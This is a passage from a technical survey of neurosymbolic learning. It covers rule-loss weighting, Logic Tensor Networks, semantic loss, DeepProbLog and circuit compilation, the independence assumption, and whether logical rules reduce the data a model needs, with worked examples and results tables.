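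| Logic for "if-then" | Chosen λ | Correct predictions | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | – | 77.6% | 84.3% |
| DL2 | 0.6 | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| Reichenbach | 0.8 | 76.8% | 92.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 4 | 64.6% | 97.3% |

The Łukasiewicz version lost 13 points of accuracy to gain 13 points of rule satisfaction, a trade few developers would accept. The Reichenbach version achieved most of that gain while losing less than one point of accuracy. Part of this difference comes from the choice of λ, since a bad value can make a good logic score below a poor one. Searching for λ also took too much computation to be practical. Accuracy rose and fell irregularly as λ increased, so results at a few values did not predict the others, and short runs did not reliably predict long ones.

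A fixed weight can balance two losses at one point in training and leave them badly unbalanced later, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes. The paper describes two remedies. ReLoBRaLo raises the weight of whichever loss is falling more slowly, and GradNorm, which takes more computation, balances the sizes of the gradients.

Flinkow and colleagues took the second approach and recomputed λ during training:

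λ = α · ‖∇L_data‖ / ‖∇L_rules‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a gradient. They set α to 0.5 for every logic, which makes the rules' contribution to each update half as long as the data's. This compares logics whose losses have different scales more fairly than a constant λ would.

It also gives the labels priority. Even if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, half of the data's gradient is left over, so a small enough step of plain gradient descent always lowers the data loss, though it may raise the rule loss. The formula needs a safeguard for rules that are nearly satisfied, because λ grows without limit as the rules' gradient approaches zero.

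*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) avoids choosing a weight. It treats the amount by which the network violates a rule as a random quantity and determines its variance during training. Training reaches an equilibrium at which accuracy and rule satisfaction can't both improve. Many compromises fit that description, though, and a developer might have preferred a different one.

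### What happens to contradictions

The toy knowledge base about fourteen people contradicts itself, so no setting of the parameters can satisfy it completely. Person f, for example, smokes and does not have cancer, but one rule is that smoking causes cancer.

The table covers only the three formulas about f: smokes(f), ¬cancer(f) and smokes(f) → cancer(f). It shows the output values that give the highest satisfaction level when the knowledge base contains one, four or ten copies of the rule. These values are for the product operators with p = 2, assuming that training can set the two outputs freely.

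| Copies of the rule | smokes(f) | cancer(f) | Truth value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10 (equally good) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

With one copy, training weakens all three formulas a little, and the network still classifies f as a smoker without cancer. With more than four copies, the trained network contradicts one of the facts. It classifies f as either a smoker with cancer or a non-smoker without cancer, depending on its initial outputs.

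Duplicates like this are easy to create by accident. Badreddine and colleagues' list includes both "smokers have cancer" and "people without cancer do not smoke". The product implication gives both statements the same truth value, so the rule counts twice.

In the first experiment on this example, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez trained one network on the facts alone and another on the facts and rules. The first reached a satisfaction level of about 1, with outputs for smoking close to 0 or 1. The rules let the second network predict cancer for i and n, the two smokers whose health was unknown, and infer that m is a friend of i because i is a friend of m. But its outputs for the given facts were less certain. In the second group of people, the outputs for smoking were about 0.84 for smokers and between 0.14 and 0.19 for the others.

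All the rules ended with truth values above 90% except "smoking causes cancer", which reached 77%. In the first group, two of the eight people, f and g, smoke and don't have cancer. The rule that friends of smokers smoke also has two exceptions there, but they hardly affect its truth value because the rule ranges over 64 ordered pairs of people. The higher percentages therefore don't mean that the other rules fit the facts better.

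Badreddine and colleagues found a similar compromise in their later version. Training slightly altered the facts about f and g, and it left the rule about friends of smokers partly unsatisfied because satisfying it would have lowered the overall satisfaction level. That level doesn't show these changes, so a developer must compare the trained outputs with the original facts one by one to find which facts training has overridden.

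*Logical Neural Networks* (2020) handles the same example with networks that learn a weight for each input to a connective and relax the bounds on the truth values of the rules. This leaves more of a record, because a developer can see which bounds had to be relaxed.

### Asking a trained network new questions

After training, a developer can evaluate any formula that uses the same symbols, including formulas that were not in the knowledge base. Badreddine and colleagues call this a truth query. It returns one number if the formula has no free variables, and otherwise a number for each case. The developer can also put new data into the variables, such as pictures from a test set, or ask for the value of a term, such as the predicted price of a house.

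Badreddine and colleagues tracked three queries while training the crab classifier. "Blue crabs are not orange" became true, and "blue crabs are orange" and "blue crabs are male" became false. The first result is unsurprising because the knowledge base already contained the rule that no crab is both blue and orange. Under the product operators, the query and the rule are the same function, 1 − b·o, where b and o are the outputs for blue and orange.

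The smoking example includes a better test, the query "everyone with cancer smokes", which approached true although the rules state only the converse. The two people known to have cancer both smoke, and the rules led the network to predict cancer for other smokers, so the result reflects a pattern among these fourteen people rather than a deduction from the rules. The value of such answers as explanations also depends on whether the predicates have kept their intended meanings.

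### "A or B, therefore A"

In logic, a conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every situation where the premises are true. Badreddine and colleagues adapt this definition to degrees of truth. A formula follows from a knowledge base at a threshold q, between ½ and 1, if every grounding with a satisfaction level of at least q gives the formula a truth value of at least q. Training produces only one of these groundings, and the result of a query applies only to that one.

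Their example is the invalid argument "A or B, therefore A". The knowledge base contains the single formula "A or B", and the parameters are the two truth values a and b, both starting at 0. The satisfaction level is

a + b − a·b

Its derivative is 1 − b with respect to a, and 1 − a with respect to b. Since a and b start equal, they rise together until both are 1. All ten training runs ended there, and in each the query "is A true?" returned 1. Someone relying on these runs would conclude that A follows from "A or B", but the grounding with a = 0 and b = 1 satisfies the premise and makes the conclusion false.

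The identical starting values contribute to this failure. If a starts at 0.1 and b at 0.6, plain gradient ascent brings b to 1 when a is only about 0.19. The gradient for a is then zero, so a stays there and the error is visible. Random restarts can therefore help with two parameters, but with millions they cover very little of the space of groundings.

Badreddine and colleagues recommend searching for a counterexample directly, which they call reasoning by refutation. The search lowers the truth value of the conclusion and adds a penalty if the satisfaction level of the knowledge base falls below q:

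minimise: truth value of A + penalty(q − satisfaction level)

A fixed penalty would have no gradient, so the method uses one that grows in proportion to the shortfall below q and is nearly flat above it. With q = 0.95 and a slope of 10, the derivatives at the start are −9 for a and −10 for b, so both values rise. Once "A or B" is true enough, the search improves the objective mainly by lowering a, while b rises to keep the premise satisfied. It ends at a = 0 and b = 1, the counterexample that ordinary training missed.

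A counterexample shows that the conclusion does not follow from the knowledge base. Gradient descent may miss one by stopping in a local minimum, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that the conclusion follows. Badreddine and colleagues assume that it does in that case.

The definition is also weak enough that a knowledge base may not entail one of its own formulas. Suppose a knowledge base has 400 formulas, and a grounding makes 399 fully true and one fully false. With p = 2, the satisfaction level is 1 − √(1/400) = 0.95. At q = 0.95, the false formula therefore does not follow from the knowledge base.

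### How well do these networks deduce?

Bianchi and Hitzler (2019), in *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, tested whether the original version of the software could draw conclusions that a simple logic program would get entirely right. They trained it on facts and rules, then compared its outputs with the complete list of correct conclusions. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links the network finds).

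In the first test, the facts linked 25 categories to their immediate parents, as in "a cat is a feline". The main rule was that subclass relations chain together, so a cat is also a mammal and an animal. The best network had a satisfaction level of 0.99. It found 55 of the 81 correct links and added 36 false ones, giving an F1 score of 0.64, or 0.51 on the links not already among the facts. It correctly classified cats as animals but also gave "cats are birds" a value close to 1. Its accuracy was 89%, compared with 85% for answering "no" to everything.

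The high satisfaction level is expected, because the chaining rule ranges over every triple of categories and holds vacuously for most of them, where the "if" half is false. The best network also used the plain mean for "for all", so thousands of these cases outweigh the violations.

The second test used 22 parent-child links among 17 people. The network received six rules about parents and ancestors but no facts about ancestors. Bianchi and Hitzler then added two more rules, which state that an ancestor's ancestor and a parent's parent are both ancestors. A theorem prover would derive the same ancestors from either set of rules, but the network did better with all eight.

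| | F1, all ancestors | F1, beyond parents | Precision, beyond parents | Recall, beyond parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Eight rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Rules act as training signals for these networks, so a logically redundant rule can still improve the result. Someone writing a knowledge base therefore can't judge it only by what follows logically from it. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Bianchi and Hitzler tried several settings and reported the ones with the highest F1 score, which can't be computed without the right answers.

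Across many runs of the ancestor task, networks with higher satisfaction levels made smaller errors. A low level is therefore a good reason to distrust a network's conclusions, but the taxonomy test shows that even a level of 0.99 does not make them reliable.

Bianchi and Hitzler also compared a Logic Tensor Network with a plain neural network, training both on 200 facts about parents and ancestors. On unseen ancestor pairs, the plain network was 84% accurate, the same as always answering "no", while the Logic Tensor Network, which also had rules, reached 89%. The paper reports a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.12 for the plain network, which is impossible at that accuracy. Swapping the two figures makes them nearly fit. If they were swapped, the plain network found about one in eight of the true ancestor pairs, compared with two in three for the network with rules.

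Training time grew steeply with the number of variables in a rule. With 30 individuals and 30 predicates, 5,000 passes took 14 seconds for rules about single individuals, 150 seconds for pairs and 6,500 seconds (almost two hours) for triples. Deduction depends on chaining rules, which are all about triples.

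## Using probabilities instead of degrees of truth

The main alternative to fuzzy logic is to treat an output of 0.7 for "chair" as a 70% chance that the object is a chair. The network's outputs then determine the probability that a rule is true, with no need to choose a t-norm. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned this probability into a loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*.

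### The semantic loss

An assignment makes each yes-or-no variable in a formula true or false. Imagine drawing an assignment at random by flipping a separate biased coin for every output of the network. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this assignment satisfies the formula:

L = −log Σ (over satisfying assignments) Π (true variables) pᵢ · Π (false variables) (1 − pᵢ)

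For example, a network might output 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, where the rule is "exactly one of A, B and C is true". Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy this rule.

| True variable | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.07 |

The total is 0.47, so the loss is −log 0.47 ≈ 0.755. Logicians call a satisfying assignment a model of the formula, and this calculation is called weighted model counting because each model is weighted by its probability. If all three outputs were 0.5, each assignment would have probability 1/8, and the total would be the number of models divided by eight, or 3/8.

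The derivatives of the total are +0.18 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.15 for C. Training therefore raises A, which is already the highest output, and lowers B and C.

These three outputs add up to 1, like the outputs of a softmax. If a developer treated them as a single three-way choice, the rule would hold with probability 1 and give no gradient. Xu and colleagues' formula treats each output as a separate variable, even after a softmax, so the loss approaches 0 only when one output approaches 1. On an unlabelled picture, this loss pushes the network towards a single class.

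### Why the wording of a rule no longer matters

The usual way to write "exactly one of A, B and C" uses four clauses:

(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ C) ∧ ¬(B ∧ C)

The product operators give these clauses the truth values 0.72, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.94, which multiply to about 0.52. If the developer instead lists the three permitted cases and joins them with "or", the same operators give 0.41. Repeating the clause about A and B in the first version lowers the product from 0.52 to 0.44.

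Multiplying two probabilities is correct only if the statements are independent, but these clauses share variables. For example, if A is false, the second and third clauses both hold. In the other version, the product "or" gives the wrong result because it subtracts a term for overlap. The three permitted cases can't overlap, so their probabilities should be added.

The semantic loss depends only on which assignments satisfy the formula, so two equivalent formulas always have the same loss. Xu and colleagues also show that making a rule stricter never lowers the loss, and that a formula consisting of one label gives the ordinary loss −log p. They prove that only the semantic loss and its multiples satisfy all their axioms, though the axioms already treat the outputs as independent.

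Probabilities also obey the classical laws that fuzzy operators break. "A and A" has the same probability as A, and "A or not A" has probability 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas's impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers operators that compute the value of a conjunction from the values of its parts. The probabilities of the parts do not determine the probability of a conjunction. If A has probability 0.5, so does "not A", but "A and A" has probability 0.5 while "A and not A" has probability 0. The computation therefore has to take the whole formula into account, which takes a lot of computing time.

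Exact probabilities don't remove every problem with fuzzy rules. If each variable occurs only once in a rule, the product operators already give the exact probability. For example, the chair rule has the value 0.615 under both methods, so the semantic loss also lowers the outputs for "chair" and "partOf". Training on "all ravens are black" also still pushes the network towards "not a raven".

### Counting with circuits

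Twenty variables have about a million assignments, and each additional variable doubles that number. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm is fast for every formula, but many formulas have a structure that lets an algorithm compute the count without listing every assignment.

An algorithm can compute the probability of "exactly one" by going through the outputs in order and tracking the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has.

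| After | None true | Exactly one true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 | 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.47 |

With a thousand classes, the original formula needs about a million multiplications, while this method needs about three thousand.

The table is a small arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results. Its answer is exact because the parts it multiplies share no variables (decomposability) and the alternatives it adds can't be true together (determinism). The four-clause formula has neither property, so software first has to convert it into an equivalent formula that has both, a step called knowledge compilation. After that, computing the probability and its gradient takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and the same circuit works for every new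 set of outputs.

Xu and colleagues used compiled circuits to train a network to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid. The grid has 24 edges, which can be combined in about 17 million ways, most of which aren't paths. They added a rule that the output must be a path between the two given points, which raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70% and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%, because the network was no longer optimising each edge separately.

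### DeepProbLog

*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that the semantic loss handles only propositional logic, which has no predicates over objects and no quantifiers. A first-order rule must therefore be instantiated first. DeepProbLog automates this step. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (*DeepProbLog*, 2018) built it on ProbLog, a programming language whose programs consist of if-then rules and facts with probabilities.

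In one ProbLog example, the probability of a burglary is 0.1 and that of an earthquake is 0.2. Either one sets off an alarm. If the alarm sounds, Mary hears it with probability 0.5, and she calls if she hears it. ProbLog takes four steps to find the probability that Mary calls.

1. It instantiates the rules that the question depends on, leaving out those about other neighbours.
2. It rewrites them as one formula about the uncertain facts: hears ∧ (burglary ∨ earthquake).
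3. It compiles this formula into a circuit.
4. It evaluates the circuit from the bottom up, which gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

DeepProbLog adds neural predicates, whose probabilities come from a network instead of being fixed in the program. Each node of the circuit carries a probability and its derivatives. An addition node adds the derivatives, and a multiplication node combines them by the product rule. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradients from the network's outputs to its parameters.

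Another of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples is a game with two coins and an urn. The player wins if at least one coin shows heads or if the ball drawn from the urn is red. A network looks at pictures of the coins, but the training data record only wins and losses. Suppose the network gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for heads, and the program gives the ball a probability of 0.5 for red. The probability of winning is

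1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96

If the player wins, seven of the eight combinations remain possible, and the loss is only 0.04. If the player loses, both coins must show tails and the ball can't be red. The loss is then 3.2, and its derivative with respect to the first coin's output of 0.9 is 10, so training strongly corrects that output. A lost game therefore gives as much information as labelling both coins and the ball.

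Digit addition works the same way. DeepProbLog adds the probabilities of all the digit combinations that give the sum, so a perfect network gets a probability of 1 for a sum of 130. Logic Tensor Networks with p = 1 give it 0.014, because they divide the same total by the 69 possible combinations.

### What exact counting costs

Compilation can produce very large circuits. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Dos Martires, 2024) reports 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and just over a million for three-digit numbers.

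Until recently, evaluating the circuits was slow too, because software computed the nodes one at a time. KLay arranges the nodes in layers and computes each layer in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). The table gives the time to evaluate a circuit and its gradient for a batch of 128 examples, and the last column gives the time for the neural network.

| Task | Circuit nodes before KLay | One node at a time, CPU | KLay, GPU | Neural network, GPU |
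|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 2,408 | 17 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Paths in a 4 × 4 grid | 6,610 | 46 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Paths on a 12 × 12 game map | 1,110,234 | 11,485 ms | 1.6 ms | 2.8 ms |

On the largest task, KLay is about 7,000 times faster, and evaluating the logic takes less time than running the network. But these times exclude compilation, which KLay doesn't speed up. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*). *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses the semantic loss with KLay, but one of its benchmarks leaves out problems whose circuits were too large. Published results may therefore make compilation look more practical than it is.

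*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) replaces compilation with a search. The system fixes one variable at a time and checks whether the values so far determine if the rule holds. If the rule is "exactly one of A, B and C is true", making A and B true breaks it whatever C is, so the search doesn't try values for C. The system could add numbers with seven or more digits, a task on which ProbLog ran out of time. This test used random digit probabilities and measured only the reasoning.

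The search can also stop early and still give guaranteed bounds on the probability. After covering every case in which A is true, it has found cases with a total probability of 0.28 that satisfy the rule and cases with a total of 0.22 that break it, so the exact probability must lie between 0.28 and 0.78. These bounds apply only to the probability, and training also needs its gradient.

Marra and colleagues describe several other approximations.

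- Sampling methods estimate the gradient from a limited number of random assignments.
- A-NeSI trains an additional neural network to predict the results of the probabilistic reasoning, so that later queries are fast.
- Pseudo-likelihood scores each variable given the values of the others, which avoids the sum over all assignments. Researchers have used it to train on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids.

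Another system, Scallop, keeps only the k most probable derivations of an answer. If k is 3 and the digits sum to 9, it would count three of the ten possible pairs of digits. This approximation doesn't always save time. In Maene and colleagues' test on two-digit addition, Scallop took 601 seconds for one pass through the data, compared with 323 for DeepProbLog, which is exact, and 1.3 for DeepProbLog with KLay.

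### The independence assumption

The semantic loss multiplies one probability per output, so it assumes that the outputs are independent given the picture, meaning that learning whether one variable is true would not change the probability of another. This assumption is harmless when the picture is clear and every output is close to 0 or 1, but it causes problems when the network has good reason to be unsure.

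Suppose exactly one of a red and a green light is on, and fog makes it impossible to see which. The right answer is a 50% chance of "only red" and a 50% chance of "only green". A network with independent outputs can set both lights to 0.5, but this gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25. Half the probability then goes to "both" and "neither", which the rule forbids, so the loss is 0.69.

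The loss reaches 0 only if the network assigns a probability of 1 to one colour. If the outputs start at 0.51 for red and 0.49 for green, training raises red and lowers green until the probability of red is 1, even though the only basis for favouring red is a small difference in the initial random parameters.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove a general version of this. Independent outputs have a semantic loss of 0 only if the outputs fixed at exactly 0 or 1 are enough on their own to guarantee the rule. For "at most one light is on", it is enough to fix one light as off, and the other output can take any value. "Exactly one" requires fixing both.

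The solutions for "exactly one" are also isolated from each other. On any path from "only red" to "only green", the two outputs are equal at some point. If both are a, the rule's probability is 2a(1 − a), which is at most 0.5, so the loss rises to at least 0.69. Gradient descent is unlikely to cross such a barrier after it has settled on the wrong colour. Digit addition has isolated solutions too.

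Van Krieken and colleagues show that several fuzzy logics have the same bias towards certainty, though they haven't proved it as generally as they have for probabilities.

### Is independence really to blame?

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blame the bias on missing negative examples. They represented each traffic light by two handwritten digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The training labels indicated only whether at most one light was on. A network with independent outputs learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the examples with both lights on, the network classified both lights as off in every picture.

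Negative examples are useful here because the rule is broken only when both digits are ones, so a violation determines both labels, as a loss does in the coin game. But negative examples aren't available for most rules in a knowledge base. If a rule holds for every real traffic light, no photograph will show a violation. Faronius and Dos Martires reply that semi-supervised training combines the rule with an ordinary loss on labelled examples, which can supply the missing evidence. This requires enough labels of the right kind.

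*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) responds with a task that does include negative examples. Each example has two pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and the label indicates whether the digits differ. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. This is a reasoning shortcut, and no amount of data of this kind can expose it, because the swapped digits still give the correct label for every pair.

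A network that took this ambiguity into account would give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each when the digits differ. Independent outputs can't represent that distribution, and they end up confident in one of the two pairs, largely by chance.

### More expressive outputs

The simplest remedy is a single softmax over all combinations of values. This can represent any distribution, but it needs 2ⁿ outputs for n variables. An autoregressive network needs fewer outputs because it predicts the first variable, then the second given the value of the first, and so on.

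Van Krieken and colleagues tested both designs with the semantic loss and with a "uniform" loss, which favours equal probabilities for all permitted combinations. Every version in the table predicted the labels with at least 99.7% accuracy. Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on the digits, in percentage points.

| Outputs and loss | Traffic lights: digits correct | Calibration error | Different digits: digits correct | Calibration error |
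|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| One softmax, semantic | 69.3% | 29.7 | 53.6% | 45.0 |
| One softmax, uniform | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, semantic | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

On the second task, no method can be expected to identify the digits reliably, so the useful result is a low calibration error. More expressive outputs alone don't achieve this, since the autoregressive network trained with the semantic loss is as overconfident as the independent one. The uniform loss corrects most of the overconfidence, but on the traffic lights it lowers the autoregressive network's accuracy by 11 points. To choose between the losses, a developer would therefore need to know whether the labels leave the concepts ambiguous.

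Another option is a mixture, which averages several sets of independent outputs. For the light in the fog, one set can give red a probability of 1 and the other can do the same for green, with a weight of one half each. This gives the right answer and a loss of 0. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that two sets are enough to connect the isolated solutions, but representing every possible uncertainty takes more. "Exactly one of n" needs n sets, two two-digit numbers that add up to 130 need 69, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The BEARS system trains an ensemble of networks for this purpose. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) covers ensembles and diffusion models as two ways to make a network's uncertainty reflect such ambiguities.

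In DeepProbLog, the programmer can also add the dependence to the program. A hidden random choice could select "red" or "green", and two rules could then set both lights from that choice. Marra and colleagues therefore call independence a modelling choice rather than a limit of the field. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that the language can express the dependence, but note that the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs without such random choices.

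## Whether rules reduce the data a model needs

The best-known evidence that rules reduce the data a model needs comes from digit addition, where each training example is a pair of digit images labelled only with their sum. Badreddine and colleagues compared Logic Tensor Networks with a plain neural network given no rule about addition, using training sets of different sizes.

### Digit addition with and without the rule

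The plain network runs the same image-recognition layers on each picture. Further layers combine the results and choose one of the 19 possible sums, or one of 199 if the numbers have two digits. The Logic Tensor Network classifies each digit, and its answer counts as correct if the predicted digits give the right sum. The table gives accuracy on test sums. The DeepProbLog figures come from that system's developers.

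| | One digit, 30,000 examples | One digit, 3,000 examples | Two digits, 15,000 examples | Two digits, 1,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.95% | 70.59% | 47.19% | 2.07% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.04% | 93.49% | 95.37% | 88.21% |
| DeepProbLog | 97.20% | 92.18% | 95.16% | 87.21% |

With 30,000 one-digit examples, the rule halves the error rate, from about 4% to 2%, and with 3,000 it cuts the rate from 29% to 6.5%. On two-digit numbers, the plain network learns almost nothing from 1,500 examples. It is about as accurate as a network that always answers "99", which would be right about 1% of the time.

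*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) attributes the gap to what each network has to learn. The plain network must learn the answer for each of 100 digit combinations, while the network with the rule only has to recognise ten digits. Pairs of two-digit numbers have 10,000 combinations, so 1,500 examples leave at least 85% unseen.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The Logic Tensor Network gets a sum right only if it recognises every digit, apart from rare cases where errors cancel out. Its accuracy of 93.49% on one-digit sums therefore implies that it recognises about 96.7% of digits, and 88.21% on two-digit sums implies 96.9%. Both results come from training sets of 6,000 pictures. With 60,000 pictures, the same calculation gives 99.0% for one-digit sums and 98.8% for two-digit sums. With the rule, accuracy on digits depends on the number of pictures and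 hardly at all on the length of the numbers.

The task is also unusually favourable to rules, because few real knowledge bases determine their concepts as completely as this one does. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that the full set of digit combinations leaves only one way to assign digits to pictures. A sum of 0 means that both pictures are zeros, and when any other picture is paired with a known zero, the sum is that picture's digit.

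### What a fair baseline would be

In this comparison, the rule-based systems are given the rules of arithmetic, while the plain network must learn them from examples. *NeurASP* (2023), which reuses DeepProbLog's baseline, reports that the plain network has more parameters than the digit classifier in the rule-based systems, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain the plain network's poor results.

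A fair baseline would have the same knowledge of arithmetic without the logic. If a(d) and b(d) are the network's outputs for digit d on the two pictures, the probability that the sum is n is

P(n) = Σ a(d) · b(n − d)

A programmer can compute P(n), the probability that the digits sum to n, in a few lines of ordinary code and train the network on the loss −log P(n). DeepProbLog uses the same loss, and Logic Tensor Networks can use a scaled version of it, so this baseline should need about as little data as they do. The reduction in data comes from building in the rules of addition, and the logical systems provide a general language for stating such knowledge.

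The tests of DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and NeurASP compare each system with a plain network that has to learn addition from examples, not with one that has addition built in.

Badreddine and colleagues' system also uses arithmetic after training, when it adds the predicted digits. The large saving in data therefore does not show how much a rule helps when developers use it only as a training penalty and then discard it.

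The figures for the plain network and Logic Tensor Networks also average only the best ten of 15 runs, which leaves out the roughly one in five Logic Tensor Network runs that got stuck. If three of the 15 runs with 30,000 examples stayed at 10%, the accuracy of always answering "9", the Logic Tensor Network average over all 15 would be about 80%, well below the plain network's 95.95%. A developer can spot and restart a run that fails at the start, so these failures add more to the computing time than to the data needed. But choosing the best ten also drops some runs that didn't get stuck, which slightly inflates the averages.

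### One rule and many unlabelled pictures

Semi-supervised classification is a harder test of whether rules reduce the data a model needs, because the rule doesn't contain the answer to the task. Xu and colleagues used the semantic loss to train a network to classify handwritten digits, with the rule that every picture belongs to exactly one class. They kept the labels for 100 or 1,000 pictures and used the remaining pictures, about 50,000, without labels.

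| | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, labelled pictures only | 78.46% | 94.26% |
| Self-training | 72.55% | 87.43% |
| Entropy penalty | 96.27% | 98.32% |
| Semantic loss | 98.38% | 98.78% |
| Ladder Networks | 98.94% | 99.16% |

The entropy penalty discourages uncertain predictions without using any logical rule. With 100 labels, it achieves 17.8 of the 19.9 points that the semantic loss gains over the plain network. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training the network to make confident predictions on unlabelled pictures, which doesn't require logic. Ladder Networks, which also use no rules, did slightly better than the semantic loss.

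The results on clothing pictures are stronger. With 500 labels, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.12% to 89.49%, while Ladder Networks reached 85.18%. The plain network needed all the labels to reach 89.87%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy with 4,000 labels was 77.13% without the rule and 81.79% with it, but Xu and colleagues ran this test only once. They report no comparison with an entropy penalty for either collection, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rule. They also mention a later method without rules that beat their CIFAR-10 result by 5%.

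When every picture had a label, the rule made no difference. Accuracy on digits was 99.34% without it and 99.36% with it.

These results suggest that a model can learn digit addition with much less labelling work. Xu and colleagues' classifier recognised 98.38% of digits with 100 labelled digits, so it would get about 96.8% of one-digit sums right if ordinary code added its answers. Logic Tensor Networks reached 93.49% with 3,000 labelled sums. The comparison is loose because Xu and colleagues had about eight times as many pictures, a different network, and a separate validation set of 10,000 pictures.

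Rules can also help with fully labelled data if the outputs have a complicated structure. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, a network received people's rankings of six types of sushi and predicted how they would rank four others. Each answer consisted of 16 yes-or-no outputs, and most combinations of these are not valid rankings. Adding the rule that the outputs must form a ranking raised the share of valid answers from 2.7% to 55.3% and the share of completely correct answers from 1.0% to 13.6%. The plain network is a weak comparison, because always giving the most common of the 24 possible rankings would be right at least 4% of the time. A fairer baseline would pick the most probable valid ranking from the plain network's outputs.

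### Objects and relations in photographs

Donadello and colleagues tested rules on a more realistic task, using 10,103 photographs with labelled objects and parts. They wrote rules such as "the parts of a cat are a tail or a muzzle". The Logic Tensor Network had to classify each object and identify which objects were parts of others. Its inputs were the objects' positions and the scores from Fast R-CNN, a pretrained object detector.

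Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On indoor objects, the network with rules scored 0.800, compared with 0.756 for Fast R-CNN, which had no rules. Fast R-CNN was ahead by 0.05 on animals and 0.037 on vehicles, and its unweighted average over the three groups was slightly higher.

The comparison with Fast R-CNN also does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the Logic Tensor Network received extra training and extra inputs as well. A second Logic Tensor Network, trained on the examples alone, is a better control. Donadello and colleagues report that, for indoor objects, the network trained with rules outperformed this control on both classification and the part-of relation.

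Their direct test of data efficiency was small. They removed half of the training data for indoor objects, and the network with rules still scored 0.767 for object types and 0.623 for the part-of relation. The second figure is higher than the 0.598 it scored with all the data, so differences of this size may be due to chance. They give no result for the network without rules on half the data, so the test doesn't show whether the rules made up for the missing examples.

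When some training labels are wrong, rules can help even if every example has a label, because they contradict some of the errors. Donadello and colleagues compared a network trained with rules to one trained without them after randomly changing 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. Both networks got worse, but the one with rules declined less, and its advantage grew with the number of wrong labels.

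A later experiment shows how much such gains depend on the network. In *Representing Prior Knowledge Using Randomly, Weighted Feature Networks for Visual Relationship Detection*, Hong and Pavlic (2021) used 4,000 training photographs labelled with relations between objects. The model had to find 1,877 combinations of subject, relation and object that never occurred in training. The rules stated which types of objects can't take part in which relations. The score was the share of correct relations among the model's top 100 guesses for each photograph.

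| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| Randomly weighted network | 77.0% | 77.3% |

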